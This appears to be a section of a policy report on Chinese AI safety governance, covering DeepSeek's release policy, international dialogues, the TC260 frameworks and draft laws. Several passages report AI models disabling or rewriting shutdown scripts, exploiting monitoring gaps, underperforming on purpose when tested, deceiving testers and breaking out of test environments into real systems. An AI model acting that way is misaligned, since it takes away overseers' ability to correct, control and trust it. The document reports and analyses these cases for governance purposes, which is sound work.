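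Foreign customers provide another incentive, since they account for a growing share of Chinese AI companies' revenue, according to Graylin and colleagues. The four risk areas in DeepSeek's policy closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models, and DeepSeek and the EU both use the term "systemic risk". DeepSeek may have borrowed the list to reassure European customers and regulators. That motive would be weaker for DeepSeek than for most of its rivals, since Graylin and colleagues describe the company as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model.

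Liability may also start to affect whether companies test their systems. Under a 2026 opinion from the Supreme People's Court, a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers have a higher duty of care when a system is more autonomous, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. Careful testing of an agent would presumably help a company defend itself in court, but a company that found a serious problem and released the agent anyway might be worse off for having tested it. That could discourage testing unless courts also penalise companies that don't test.

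Competition often discourages companies from slowing down. Liu Shengyu wrote that he had no choice but to join the race, because other companies would develop their models even if he slowed down. A company that delays a release on its own for safety reasons faces the same problem. A common release rule would reduce its disadvantage, because its Chinese rivals would have to wait too.

A Lawfare article predicts that hackers will use very capable open-weight models in ways that embarrass the Communist Party, and that regulators will then restrict the release of such models. If that is right, regulators may make release conditional on hacking risk well before they do the same for loss of control, which is less likely to cause an obvious scandal.

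### What outside groups can do

Outside groups can publish results that companies would prefer to keep quiet. In October 2026 a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still exploit gaps in monitoring and disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Other groups score what companies disclose. For example, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* uses the company's public documents as evidence. Disclosure scores help check a promise of transparency, but they don't show whether a model is safe, because a company can be open about a dangerous model.

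Outside groups can also advise companies and draft rules for them to adopt. DeepSeek's policy uses categories of red lines from version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. This is the clearest case so far of a leading Chinese company adopting their work, and it is much better evidence of their influence than a company merely using the same terms. But DeepSeek chose which parts to adopt, and it relies on expert judgement where fixed numerical limits would be easier to check.

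DeepSeek's policy will be easiest to check when the company publishes a model. Future model cards must state which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish. If a model is rated L1, anyone with enough computing power can test it without guardrails and compare it with the strongest open-weight model to see whether the rating was fair. For a model rated L2 or L3, outsiders can check that the card includes the required statement, but DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin.

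Outsiders can check much less when DeepSeek keeps a model's weights private. They can test a hosted model only through the company's service, which may change without notice. If DeepSeek never releases a model, outsiders may not even know it exists, and the policy gives them no way to examine how the company uses it internally.

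## How do Chinese groups take part in international safety work?

Chinese scientists and policy scholars have taken part in most of the main international discussions of frontier AI risk since 2023, but China's large AI companies have often stayed away. The most useful result so far is a set of red lines, which researchers in China built into a model-testing framework that DeepSeek later drew on. The discussions have not led China or the United States to slow AI development.

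### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists and policy experts from China and Western countries for meetings that last a few days and end with a joint statement. The Safe AI Forum, a foreign non-profit, organises the meetings. The group first met in England in October 2023, then in Beijing in March 2024, Venice that September and Shanghai in July 2025. Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio are among the leading participants.

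The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) co-hosted the 2024 meeting in Beijing, where the scientists agreed on red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* rules out any AI system that:

- copies or improves itself unless people have expressly agreed and helped, including by building a new system as capable as itself
- unduly increases its own power and influence
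- makes people substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction
- can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- can mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

Some of these limits are easier to test than others. To test the limit on copying, a researcher can put a model in a sandbox and see whether it copies itself. The limit on power is harder to test because it depends on what "unduly" means. An office agent that buys extra cloud storage to finish a job has gained a little power, but hardly anyone would call that a breach. Even the clearer limits need someone to enforce them. Shanghai AI Lab has since provoked uncontrolled copying in its tests that looks close to the first red line, but nobody is responsible for declaring that a model has crossed it.

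On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials were enthusiastic, but enthusiasm at a private meeting doesn't commit anyone to act.

In Venice, the scientists proposed in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that developers should have to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. This puts the burden of proof on the developer rather than the regulator. An international body would coordinate the national authorities and could eventually set standards for checking their work. Countries could also make access to their markets depend on compliance. A Chinese company that wanted to sell its model in Europe, for example,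 would then need approval that European regulators trusted.

Earlier IDAIS statements had mostly treated the danger as a future one, but at the Shanghai meeting the signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control, according to Concordia AI. They called for red lines that outsiders could verify and for research into AI that is safe by design. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, signed the statement, as did Bengio, Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Concordia AI's Brian Tse. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, also signed, though few people who build leading Chinese models have endorsed such a statement.

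The trip also gave Hinton access that scientists rarely get. He met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the country's 24 most senior officials, and Long Teng, a vice-minister of science. AI safety was on the agenda at both meetings, but the official summaries don't identify the risks they discussed.

The red lines have had a practical effect in China. The 2025 framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI covers many of the same dangers, and DeepSeek drew on a later version for its release policy. Less than three years after the Beijing meeting, a leading company was using similar categories to decide whether to publish a model. This can't be credited to IDAIS alone, since American and British developers had also published safety frameworks. The international body that the scientists proposed in Venice does not exist.

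### The International AI Safety Report

China and the other countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned a regular scientific review of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each named someone to an advisory panel, but the independent experts had full control of the text.

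Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI has been one of the writers. Much of the evidence on Chinese models and rules is only in Chinese, so a writer who works in Beijing can find material that others would miss and correct misunderstandings. But people outside the writing team can't easily tell how much any one writer changed.

It's easier to show that Chinese policy experts use the report. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, cited it in May 2026 when arguing that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue. That September, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, used the report's classification of risks to suggest an agenda for talks between China and the United States. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao,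 2026) gives the three categories as misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses.

A shared classification is useful because *anquan* can mean several things. If an American official proposes to discuss AI safety, a Chinese counterpart may reasonably wonder whether that includes political content. Proposing to discuss malfunctions of frontier models instead makes the topic clear to both sides.

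### Summits and the United Nations

Chinese experts who don't work for ministries have attended the AI summits from the start. Tse took part in the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and Zhipu signed the safety commitments in Seoul. At the Paris summit, Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA to represent them diplomatically.

The Carnegie Endowment thinks that prominent Chinese figures helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one still secondary to economic growth, by attending the Bletchley summit and signing the 2023 extinction statement. This is plausible, because a Chinese professor who raised the risk of losing control of AI could then point to a meeting that a vice-minister had attended.

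Chinese companies have not taken part in every summit. When France hosted the G7 group of rich democracies in June 2026, it took the unusual step of inviting AI executives to meet the leaders. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and France's Mistral among the large AI developers and technology companies invited, but no Chinese company. This is not surprising, since China does not belong to the G7, but it meant the leaders discussed regulation without hearing from the developers of most of the best open-weight models.

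The United Nations gives Chinese experts a more secure place. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar, both served on its High-Level Advisory Body on AI, according to Concordia AI. In 2024 that body recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the UN has since created both. The dialogue will hold its second session in New York in May 2027. Zeng and Zhang were only two of about 40 members, so their share of the credit is small, but this is one of the few cases in which governments carried out a proposal from a group that included Chinese experts.

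Chinese universities also bring UN agencies to China. Tsinghua's annual forum on AI governance has had support from several, including UNESCO and the UN Development Programme, since 2020. More than 300 people, some from UN agencies, attended another Tsinghua forum in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). UN meetings suit the Chinese government's priorities well because they include poorer countries, which often care more about access to AI than about frontier risks. But they are a slower way to settle technical questions, such as how to test a model for deception.

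### Track II dialogues

Track II dialogues are talks between experts from different countries who don't formally represent their governments. Participants can suggest an idea and later drop it without embarrassing anyone. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) work in much the same way. They publish statements and lists of participants, but many other dialogues publish neither.

The best-known early example is the talks held in Geneva in July and October 2023, which became public only afterwards. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts. The experts came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, according to DailyAI, which cites the Financial Times. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, and neither did Google DeepMind, though it received a briefing. The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI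 Safety 'Secret Meeting'* describes the talks as a move towards cooperation on guardrails, but the participants announced no agreement.

The absences matter because the foreign companies sent people who could explain their own safeguards, while a Tsinghua professor could not say what Baidu would do with a dangerous model. Each side can still learn from such talks how the other thinks about risk, but the talks can't produce commitments from companies that don't attend.

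At a public conference in Hong Kong that December, Concordia AI chaired a session with people from Anthropic, xAI, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (an American think tank) and several Chinese universities. According to Concordia AI, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic presented the company's safety levels, which require stricter safeguards as models become more capable. Zhou Bowen, then a professor at Tsinghua, predicted on the same panel that aligning models would one day take more computing power than training them. Concordia and its partners at Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab also released a draft guide to best practices for frontier developers.

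Zhou later ran Shanghai AI Lab, which published its own risk framework with Concordia in 2025. This is about the best public evidence that a safety idea from an American company may have reached a Chinese laboratory through a meeting. But Anthropic had already published its policy, so Zhou could have got the idea by reading it.

More recent dialogues have dealt with emergencies. In July 2025, Concordia, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes ran a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. They used the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Fourteen months later, the Chinese and American governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The workshop may have helped some experts prepare for this, but hotlines between rival powers date back to the Cold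 War, so officials could easily have thought of the channel without it.

### The safety forums at WAIC

Many Chinese and foreign safety researchers meet at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai each July. Concordia AI has hosted a forum there since at least 2024, when the speakers included Bengio, Zhou and Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Lab. Safety is a small part of the conference. By Concordia's count, 16 of the more than 100 smaller forums in 2025 dealt with AI safety or governance, compared with 15 the year before.

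Safety got more attention on the main stages in 2025. CnAISDA held a plenary, and Zheng Nanning, a former university president, warned that AI in charge of its own training could go beyond what people can predict or control. Zheng had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April, but Concordia had not heard him speak publicly on frontier risks before. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed red lines and personnel exchanges.

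The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals, including shared platforms for safety tests that different countries would recognise and a system for sharing information about threats. Developers would not have to repeat the same tests in every country, but regulators would first have to trust each other's testers. The plan did not name anyone to carry out the proposals, and Concordia AI considered its practical effect uncertain because the conference, not the central government, issued it.

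An update to CAICT's voluntary safety commitments at the same conference added a pledge to take an active part in global dialogues on AI safety. By then 22 companies had signed the commitments. The pledge is too vague to enforce, but a company's safety staff can cite it when they ask permission to attend a foreign meeting.

WAIC 2026 was bigger and more political. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended, and that 432 of the 1,568 experts were foreign speakers. Xi Jinping gave the keynote. DigiChina's *Forum* describes the conference as an important chance for Beijing to promote its own model of global AI development. Visiting safety researchers therefore had a larger audience than before, but they were also taking part in a diplomatic event.

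*中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (龙 and 王, 2026) reports that Chinese and foreign speakers debated open-weight models at a science forum on 17 July, which Shanghai AI Lab ran under the guidance of the science ministry. Jeff Wu, an independent researcher, said he strongly favoured openness but accepted that some knowledge is too dangerous to spread. Sören Mindermann of Cambridge University thought the useful question was how to open models, not whether to. He suggested removing the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics from training data, because it is hard to make a model forget it later. He also suggested that cloud companies check who their users are, so that only trusted people can use high-risk abilities.

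Three months later, Moonshot announced that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its new Kimi model. Mindermann's speech probably wasn't the cause, because Moonshot was dealing with a different danger and researchers had proposed filtering training data well before the forum. But the similarity suggests that foreign researchers who propose such measures in Shanghai are talking to people who can use them.

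At the same forum, Xiong Hui of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's Guangzhou campus described three levels of safety: making people afraid to misuse AI, making AI unable to do harm, and making AI not want to. He said most current work was still at the first level. Gao Xinbo, the president of Xidian University, argued there that adding guardrails to a finished model no longer works, because a model that can reason can find the gaps in them.

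Concordia AI held its own forum two days later. *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (王 and 高, 2026) reports that more than 20 experts discussed risk monitoring, agents that escape control and emergency management, and that the organisers released five pieces of work, including technical tools, a grading standard and emergency plans. Speakers included Bengio, Xue Lan, the American scholar Alondra Nelson and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. Tse told Sixth Tone that people in China were now talking more about cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure. The American government is also willing to discuss these subjects.

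### Concordia AI's visit to the United States

In autumn 2026, Concordia AI made a trip to present its case to frontier AI companies. Politico reported the trip on 18 November, and other accounts, including Maxwell's for the San Francisco news site SFist, rely on that report.

The delegation attended events around the UN General Assembly in New York. *AISN #82*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that AI was a major topic among world leaders there that September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The group also met technology companies in New York and Washington and appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. In October, it visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety.

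Tse and Ng said the discussions covered Chinese research, safety concerns and whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of increasingly powerful systems. Ng said American researchers were particularly interested in whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same. They also wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies and researchers take the risks.

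It is sensible for OpenAI's staff to ask Concordia what the Chinese government would do and which concerns are widespread in China, but Concordia can answer the second question much better. It works with Chinese developers, tests their models and follows their researchers' papers, so it can distinguish widespread concerns from those of a few professors. It has no authority to speak for the government. At best, Tse and Ng can explain what Chinese officials have said and what conditions those officials might set.

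Chinese participation in international safety work matters to American researchers because the fear of losing to China is a common reason for not slowing down. An American pause might only change who reaches the most dangerous systems first if China would never reciprocate, but if it might, refusing even to ask could be a serious mistake. One briefing can't settle whether China would reciprocate, but it can make an engineer less certain that it wouldn't, an assumption that may have come mostly from American sources.

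OpenAI has not announced any change as a result of the visit. Politico reports that Google DeepMind has also joined discussions hosted by Concordia; Anthropic did not respond to Politico's request for comment. It is unclear whether the companies told the visitors anything new in return, so these exchanges may have been useful briefings but not yet a dialogue.

### How expert contacts relate to the official talks

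The Chinese and American governments held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. A former American official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the Chinese government at first gave the idea of talks "a cold shoulder", partly because it resented American export controls. The official says it eventually decided that the world expected the two countries to lead and that it had little to lose by talking. Later in 2024, the two governments agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons.

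Experts kept meeting while official US-China talks were stalled. The Venice and Shanghai dialogues, the crisis workshop and both editions of the International AI Safety Report all date from this period. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at the World Economic Forum in Davos for the official talks to resume. In May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume them.

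That agreement left most of the agenda open. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. Chinese scholars proposed other topics that same month, which Concordia AI collected:

- Xiao suggested technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents.
- Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wanted to extend the understanding on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and make it more detailed. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on red lines for its use.
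- Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but only if they were mutual. China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone, she warned.

Cai's condition matters to safety researchers because American and British groups developed many of the field's tests and concepts. Beijing would more easily accept tests that Chinese and foreign scientists designed together than American tests translated into Chinese. It would also more easily accept jointly written red lines, which is one reason Yao's and Xue's signatures on the IDAIS statements are important.

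On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another meeting due by November. Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the same time.

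Xiao's idea of an "expertise-authority gap" best explains why the official channel needs outside experts. People in companies, universities and safety groups know the most about frontier risks, but only governments can make policy or manage a national crisis. If an agent run by a company in Shenzhen escaped its test environment and shut down part of an American hospital network, American officials would have to decide quickly whether it was an attack. They could ask through the new channel, but they would have little reason to believe a Chinese official who said it was an accident. Engineers who can examine the agent's logs and explain how it escaped could make that claim credible, especially if their American counterparts already know them and use the same terms.

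Officials also find it hard to discuss tentative ideas. If a diplomat suggests that China might accept inspections of its data centres, other governments will treat this as a change of policy. A professor can make the same suggestion, hear why it would fail and come back with a better version. This freedom is most useful on questions that nobody can yet answer well, such as how each country could check that the other had slowed its AI development. But the professor's government can ignore whatever comes out of these discussions.

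Some useful cooperation happens without a meeting. Xiao describes an incident in which an OpenAI agent, during testing, reportedly got into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. An open model from China's Z.AI helped to contain the incident. Because Z.AI had published the model, responders could use it regardless of relations between the two governments.

### What stands in the way

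Xiao says researchers from the two countries have fewer chances to meet directly than they used to. She worries that those who take part in honest technical discussions may later find it harder to travel or join academic exchanges. A young researcher who expects to need a visa for the next big machine-learning conference may decide that a meeting on AI safety isn't worth the risk, even if the danger isn't real.

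Xiao recommends meeting online or in third countries, as organisers already do. They have held meetings in Geneva and Venice, and Tse has described Singapore, where Concordia has staff, as a bridge between the two sides. Meeting in a third country solves the problem of location but costs more, which favours well-known professors over the students and engineers who do much of the work.

American export controls affect both the mood of international safety work and its practical arrangements. BAAI, which co-hosted the meeting that produced the Beijing red lines, is now on the US Entity List, so American universities may hesitate to organise another event with it. The US government also kept chip controls out of the September talks, although Chinese officials had long complained about the controls.

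Americans disagree about whether such pressure helps. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate about safety in good faith, so Washington should limit the talks to narrow subjects and apply maximum pressure through export controls. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. The account from ChinaTalk's former official partly supports both. Export controls made Beijing reluctant to talk, as Xiao would expect, but it still agreed to talk while they were in force. It's harder to find evidence that pressure has produced any safety measure in China.

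Suspicion about security affects even friendly contacts. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argue the official talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument is a good way to win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Chinese security officials a reason to limit what their experts say. Some Americans, by contrast, worry that the contacts mainly serve Beijing's diplomacy.

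Some information is also dangerous to share. Testers who compare findings on whether models can help make a pathogen may have to describe which prompts worked, and a method for attacking a rival's model is useful to a spy. Experts can reduce the problem by exchanging methods and overall scores while keeping the most harmful details private. Distrust over products has made these exchanges harder. After China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models and have considered sanctions.

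Chinese technology companies have been selective about which American visitors they meet. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 they refused to meet a delegation from a commission that advises the US Congress. The delegation had arrived as the United States was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models. That same month, company leaders talked to Graylin and colleagues, who were visiting WAIC for an American policy institute. The commission was an easy visitor to turn down because it might recommend sanctions against the companies, but the refusal meant it had to write about them without hearing from them.

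The widest gap is over the pace of development. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for AI development to slow down (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said a worldwide effort would need China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering, and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to SCSP. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, told The News International (*Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it sees AI as a matter of sovereignty.

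Even someone who takes the risks seriously can understand China's position. A pause proposed by the leaders in a race tends to protect their lead, and *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) notes that China had spent the year catching up. A proposal that Chinese scientists had helped to write, and that limited what models may do instead of who may build them, would at least avoid that objection.

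Both Beijing and Washington refused. Before his September meeting with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. He had already ruled out an American slowdown when, a few weeks later, American researchers asked Concordia whether China would slow down if the United States did.

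## Do these groups influence Chinese policy?

Outside experts have helped write the official documents that brought loss of control and biological misuse into Chinese policy, but nearly all of those documents are voluntary. The experts' influence is also hard to separate from the effect of alarming incidents, or from the Communist Party's own wish to keep AI under control.

### How experts reach officials

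The most regular route to influence is a seat on a standards committee. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, asks universities, laboratories and companies to help with its texts, and in spring 2026 it admitted Concordia AI to its new working group on AI safety. Members can argue for a definition or a test before the committee settles the wording. But more than 200 organisations sent people to the group's meeting that May, so a single member has little influence.

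Ministries also get research from their own think tanks. According to Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, the four people who wrote CAICT's 2025 safety report were affiliated with CAICT, the industry alliance it leads, the industry ministry and the police ministry. The report cited a German cybersecurity centre's work on jailbreaks and Stanford University's AI Index. Foreign research can evidently reach a Chinese ministry without help from Concordia AI, so it is risky to credit a local safety group whenever a familiar idea appears in an official text.

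Some experts brief leaders in person, as Zheng Nanning did with the Politburo in April 2025. This is the most direct way to reach decision-makers, but outsiders seldom learn what the expert said about risk or whether any of them agreed.

Legal scholars publish complete drafts of laws they would like the legislature to pass, and other academics write for journals that officials may read. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warned in a long journal essay that models with their safeguards removed could make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. Experts also help the government spread policies that already exist. After TC260 publishes a framework, the regulator's website carries experts' explanations of it.

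### Three versions of one framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is a good place to look for influence because the committee has published a new version every September since 2024, so the changes can be dated.

TC260 released the first version of its framework on 9 September 2024 (Tobey, Carr and colleagues 2024, *China releases AI safety governance framework*). It included a warning about a future AI that copies itself and seeks power. Six months earlier, the scientists at the Beijing dialogue had presented similar red lines to senior officials. The overlap suggests that the scientists may have influenced the framework, but both ideas were already common in English-language writing about AI risk, so TC260's drafters could have found them without the scientists' help.

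Version 2.0, from September 2025, has much more on weapons. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that TC260 warned of losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. "Control" here means keeping the knowledge away from dangerous people, such as terrorists who might get it from a model that looks up documents as it answers. TC260 proposed that developers leave sensitive material in these fields out of their training data.

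Version 2.0 added practical measures to the warning about loss of control over AI itself. A new appendix begins with the principle that people should keep the final decision at critical stages. TC260 also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The acknowledgements include leading laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes.

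By its third version, TC260's framework treated loss of control as a current problem as well as a future one. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists taking system privileges without permission, deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing instructions among the defects of today's models. It also describes models that rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did badly when they noticed a test, and broke out of a test environment into real systems to get a better score. Tampering with shutdown scripts would defeat the one-click control that TC260 had recommended a year earlier. The preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, with each improvement helping to produce the next, and may develop faster than people can foresee or control.

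TC260 attributes the examples in the box to industry reports and doesn't name the models or the testers. Shanghai AI Lab had tested models for deliberate underperformance in 2025, so its work may have contributed, but American and British groups had also studied this behaviour. The break-out example closely resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

Four days before TC260 released version 3.0, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that the CAC had flagged both loss of control and the risks of AI in biology. Other parts of the government have been less consistent. In November 2025, a white paper on arms control called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", but its section on biological weapons did not mention AI. China had recently co-hosted an international workshop on AI and chemical safety, which may explain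 the difference.

The organisations in charge of drafting still have close ties to the regulator. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice, names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre as bodies that TC260 brought in for version 3.0. The notice also mentions research institutes and companies but doesn't name them.

This record shows that outside experts took part, but not which passages they were responsible for. An early draft without the warning about shutdown scripts, followed by a laboratory's written comment asking for that warning, would be much better evidence. No such evidence has emerged for the passages on loss of control or biology.

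### The working group under Zhou Bowen

TC260 announced its AI safety working group on 20 March 2026, with Shanghai AI Lab's director, Zhou Bowen, as chair. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a single group previously dealt with AI safety alongside subjects such as quantum computing.

The working group matters because a voluntary framework can start to affect companies through standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect within the next nine months. Sheehan and Singer think China is likely to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

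Grading was the first of six priorities that TC260 published in April 2026. The others were security maturity, services that imitate people, agent safety, guardrails, and data protection. None mentions loss of control or biological misuse, though standards on agents and guardrails could cover part of both. A 90-page TC260 report on agents identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. It deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

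Zhou's appointment is the best evidence that someone outside the ministries has gained real influence. As chair, he can press for a standard on loss of control, and his laboratory already has tests that the group could adapt. But the laboratory he leads is state-backed, and all his vice-chairs come from state bodies. Concordia AI, an ordinary member, has a much smaller role.

The authorities may also want more outside testing. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If regulators built such a system and included frontier risks, Shanghai AI Lab or Concordia AI might have official backing to test models before release. An official at the CAC's data centre told CNR that testing still had gaps, but the ones he named were poisoned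 training data, back doors in open-source components and weak guardrails.

The framework's language has spread to other official documents. In May 2026, the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, users should also keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, according to The Straits Times. Version 2.0 of the framework had included much the same principle eight months earlier.

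### Draft laws and the power to pause AI

The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer. Three groups of legal scholars have tried to fill the gap.

In spring 2026, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) announced ten proposed changes for the fourth version of its draft. Concordia AI had helped translate the 2023 version. One change would require developers of foundation models to monitor for "extreme safety risks", including catastrophes that begin with a technical loss of control, and to take measures to prevent them. Another would extend these duties to agents. At about the same time, scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law published an article calling for emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. Some people who worked on the CASS draft also contributed to the university group's work,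 so the two are not fully independent signs of agreement.

In April 2026, a third group, at Nanjing University, published a 13-page draft "basic law", less than half the length of the other drafts. It would ban some uses of AI, such as large-scale unlawful surveillance, and leave most details to later regulations. It would also limit how the state may use AI.

Zhou Hui, who leads the CASS group, has made the boldest proposal. In an essay that *AI Safety in China #24* summarised, he argued that a future superintelligence could threaten human survival and that the State Council should have the legal power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. He called this power a "safety valve". Any suspension would be temporary, and the law would set strict conditions to prevent officials from abusing the power.

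Chinese officials can already pressure companies informally in many ways, but the proposed written power would establish who had to decide in an emergency, and its conditions would give companies some protection. Those conditions would be hard to write. If the law required proof that a model was about to cause a catastrophe, the State Council would probably act too late. A lower standard, such as one failed shutdown test, could let the council halt almost any leading developer.

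There is no sign that the government has adopted the idea of a comprehensive AI law. Zhou himself acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether one is needed. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against such a law because it would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly. When the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, it added provisions on AI to that law instead of passing a comprehensive one. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that many academic debates about AI governance had little influence on policy.

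Prospects for a law have since improved. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, and officials have since announced plans for a law covering AI's whole life cycle. Zhou had called for a law with that scope, but these plans are still a long way from giving the State Council the power to pause AI.

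### The *Qiushi* essay

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually direct warning. 青原 (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 also wrote that during an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in AI's abilities, AI might develop unintended goals and could even threaten human survival.

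According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan called Qiushi's warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs adds that some may take it as the journal's own view and not a change in policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Eleven days later, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the warning word for word on Qiushi's website, so the editors evidently didn't regard it as a mistake.

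The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. It comes after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons in a paragraph arguing that no country can manage these risks alone. Much of the rest of the essay is about unequal access to AI and the harm done by export controls. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) reprints the remedies, which include red lines, early warning and human control, but not slowing AI development. It also recommends leaving industry room to experiment and starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

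The passage names no scientist or laboratory, so it can't show that a particular group persuaded the journal. The essay also appeared on 16 November, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so it may have been meant to help Chinese diplomats argue that AI risks require international cooperation.

### What competes with frontier safety

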